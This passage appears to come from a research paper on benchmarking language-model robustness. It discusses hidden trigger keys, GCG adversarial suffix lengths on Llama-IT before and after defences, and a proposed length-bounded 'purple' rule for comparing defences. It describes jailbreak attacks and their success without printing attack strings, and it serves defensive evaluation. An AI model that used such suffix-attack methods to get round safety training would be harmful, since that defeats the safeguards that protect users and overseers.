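The hidden key guarantees that a successful input exists, so an attack that doesn't find it has fallen short. Language models otherwise lack this check. But the attack also needs some sign from the model that a guess is getting closer. Without such signs, the test would mostly measure luck, because a trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 3 × 10^23 possibilities.

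The "purple" rule would work well with a limit on length. On Llama-IT, GCG succeeded with a suffix of 20 tokens before any defence, but needed at least 100 after fine-tuning and 300 after adversarial training. The length of the shortest successful suffix could serve as a radius. Researchers could compare defences at 50 tokens, for example, and anyone could verify a break by counting the tokens and reading the reply. A better attack, or a sentence cleverly written by a person, might succeed with far fewer tokens, so these lengths are only upper bounds on the true radius, as are the results of attacks on images. The rules would also have to exclude output filters, which already solve the task completely.
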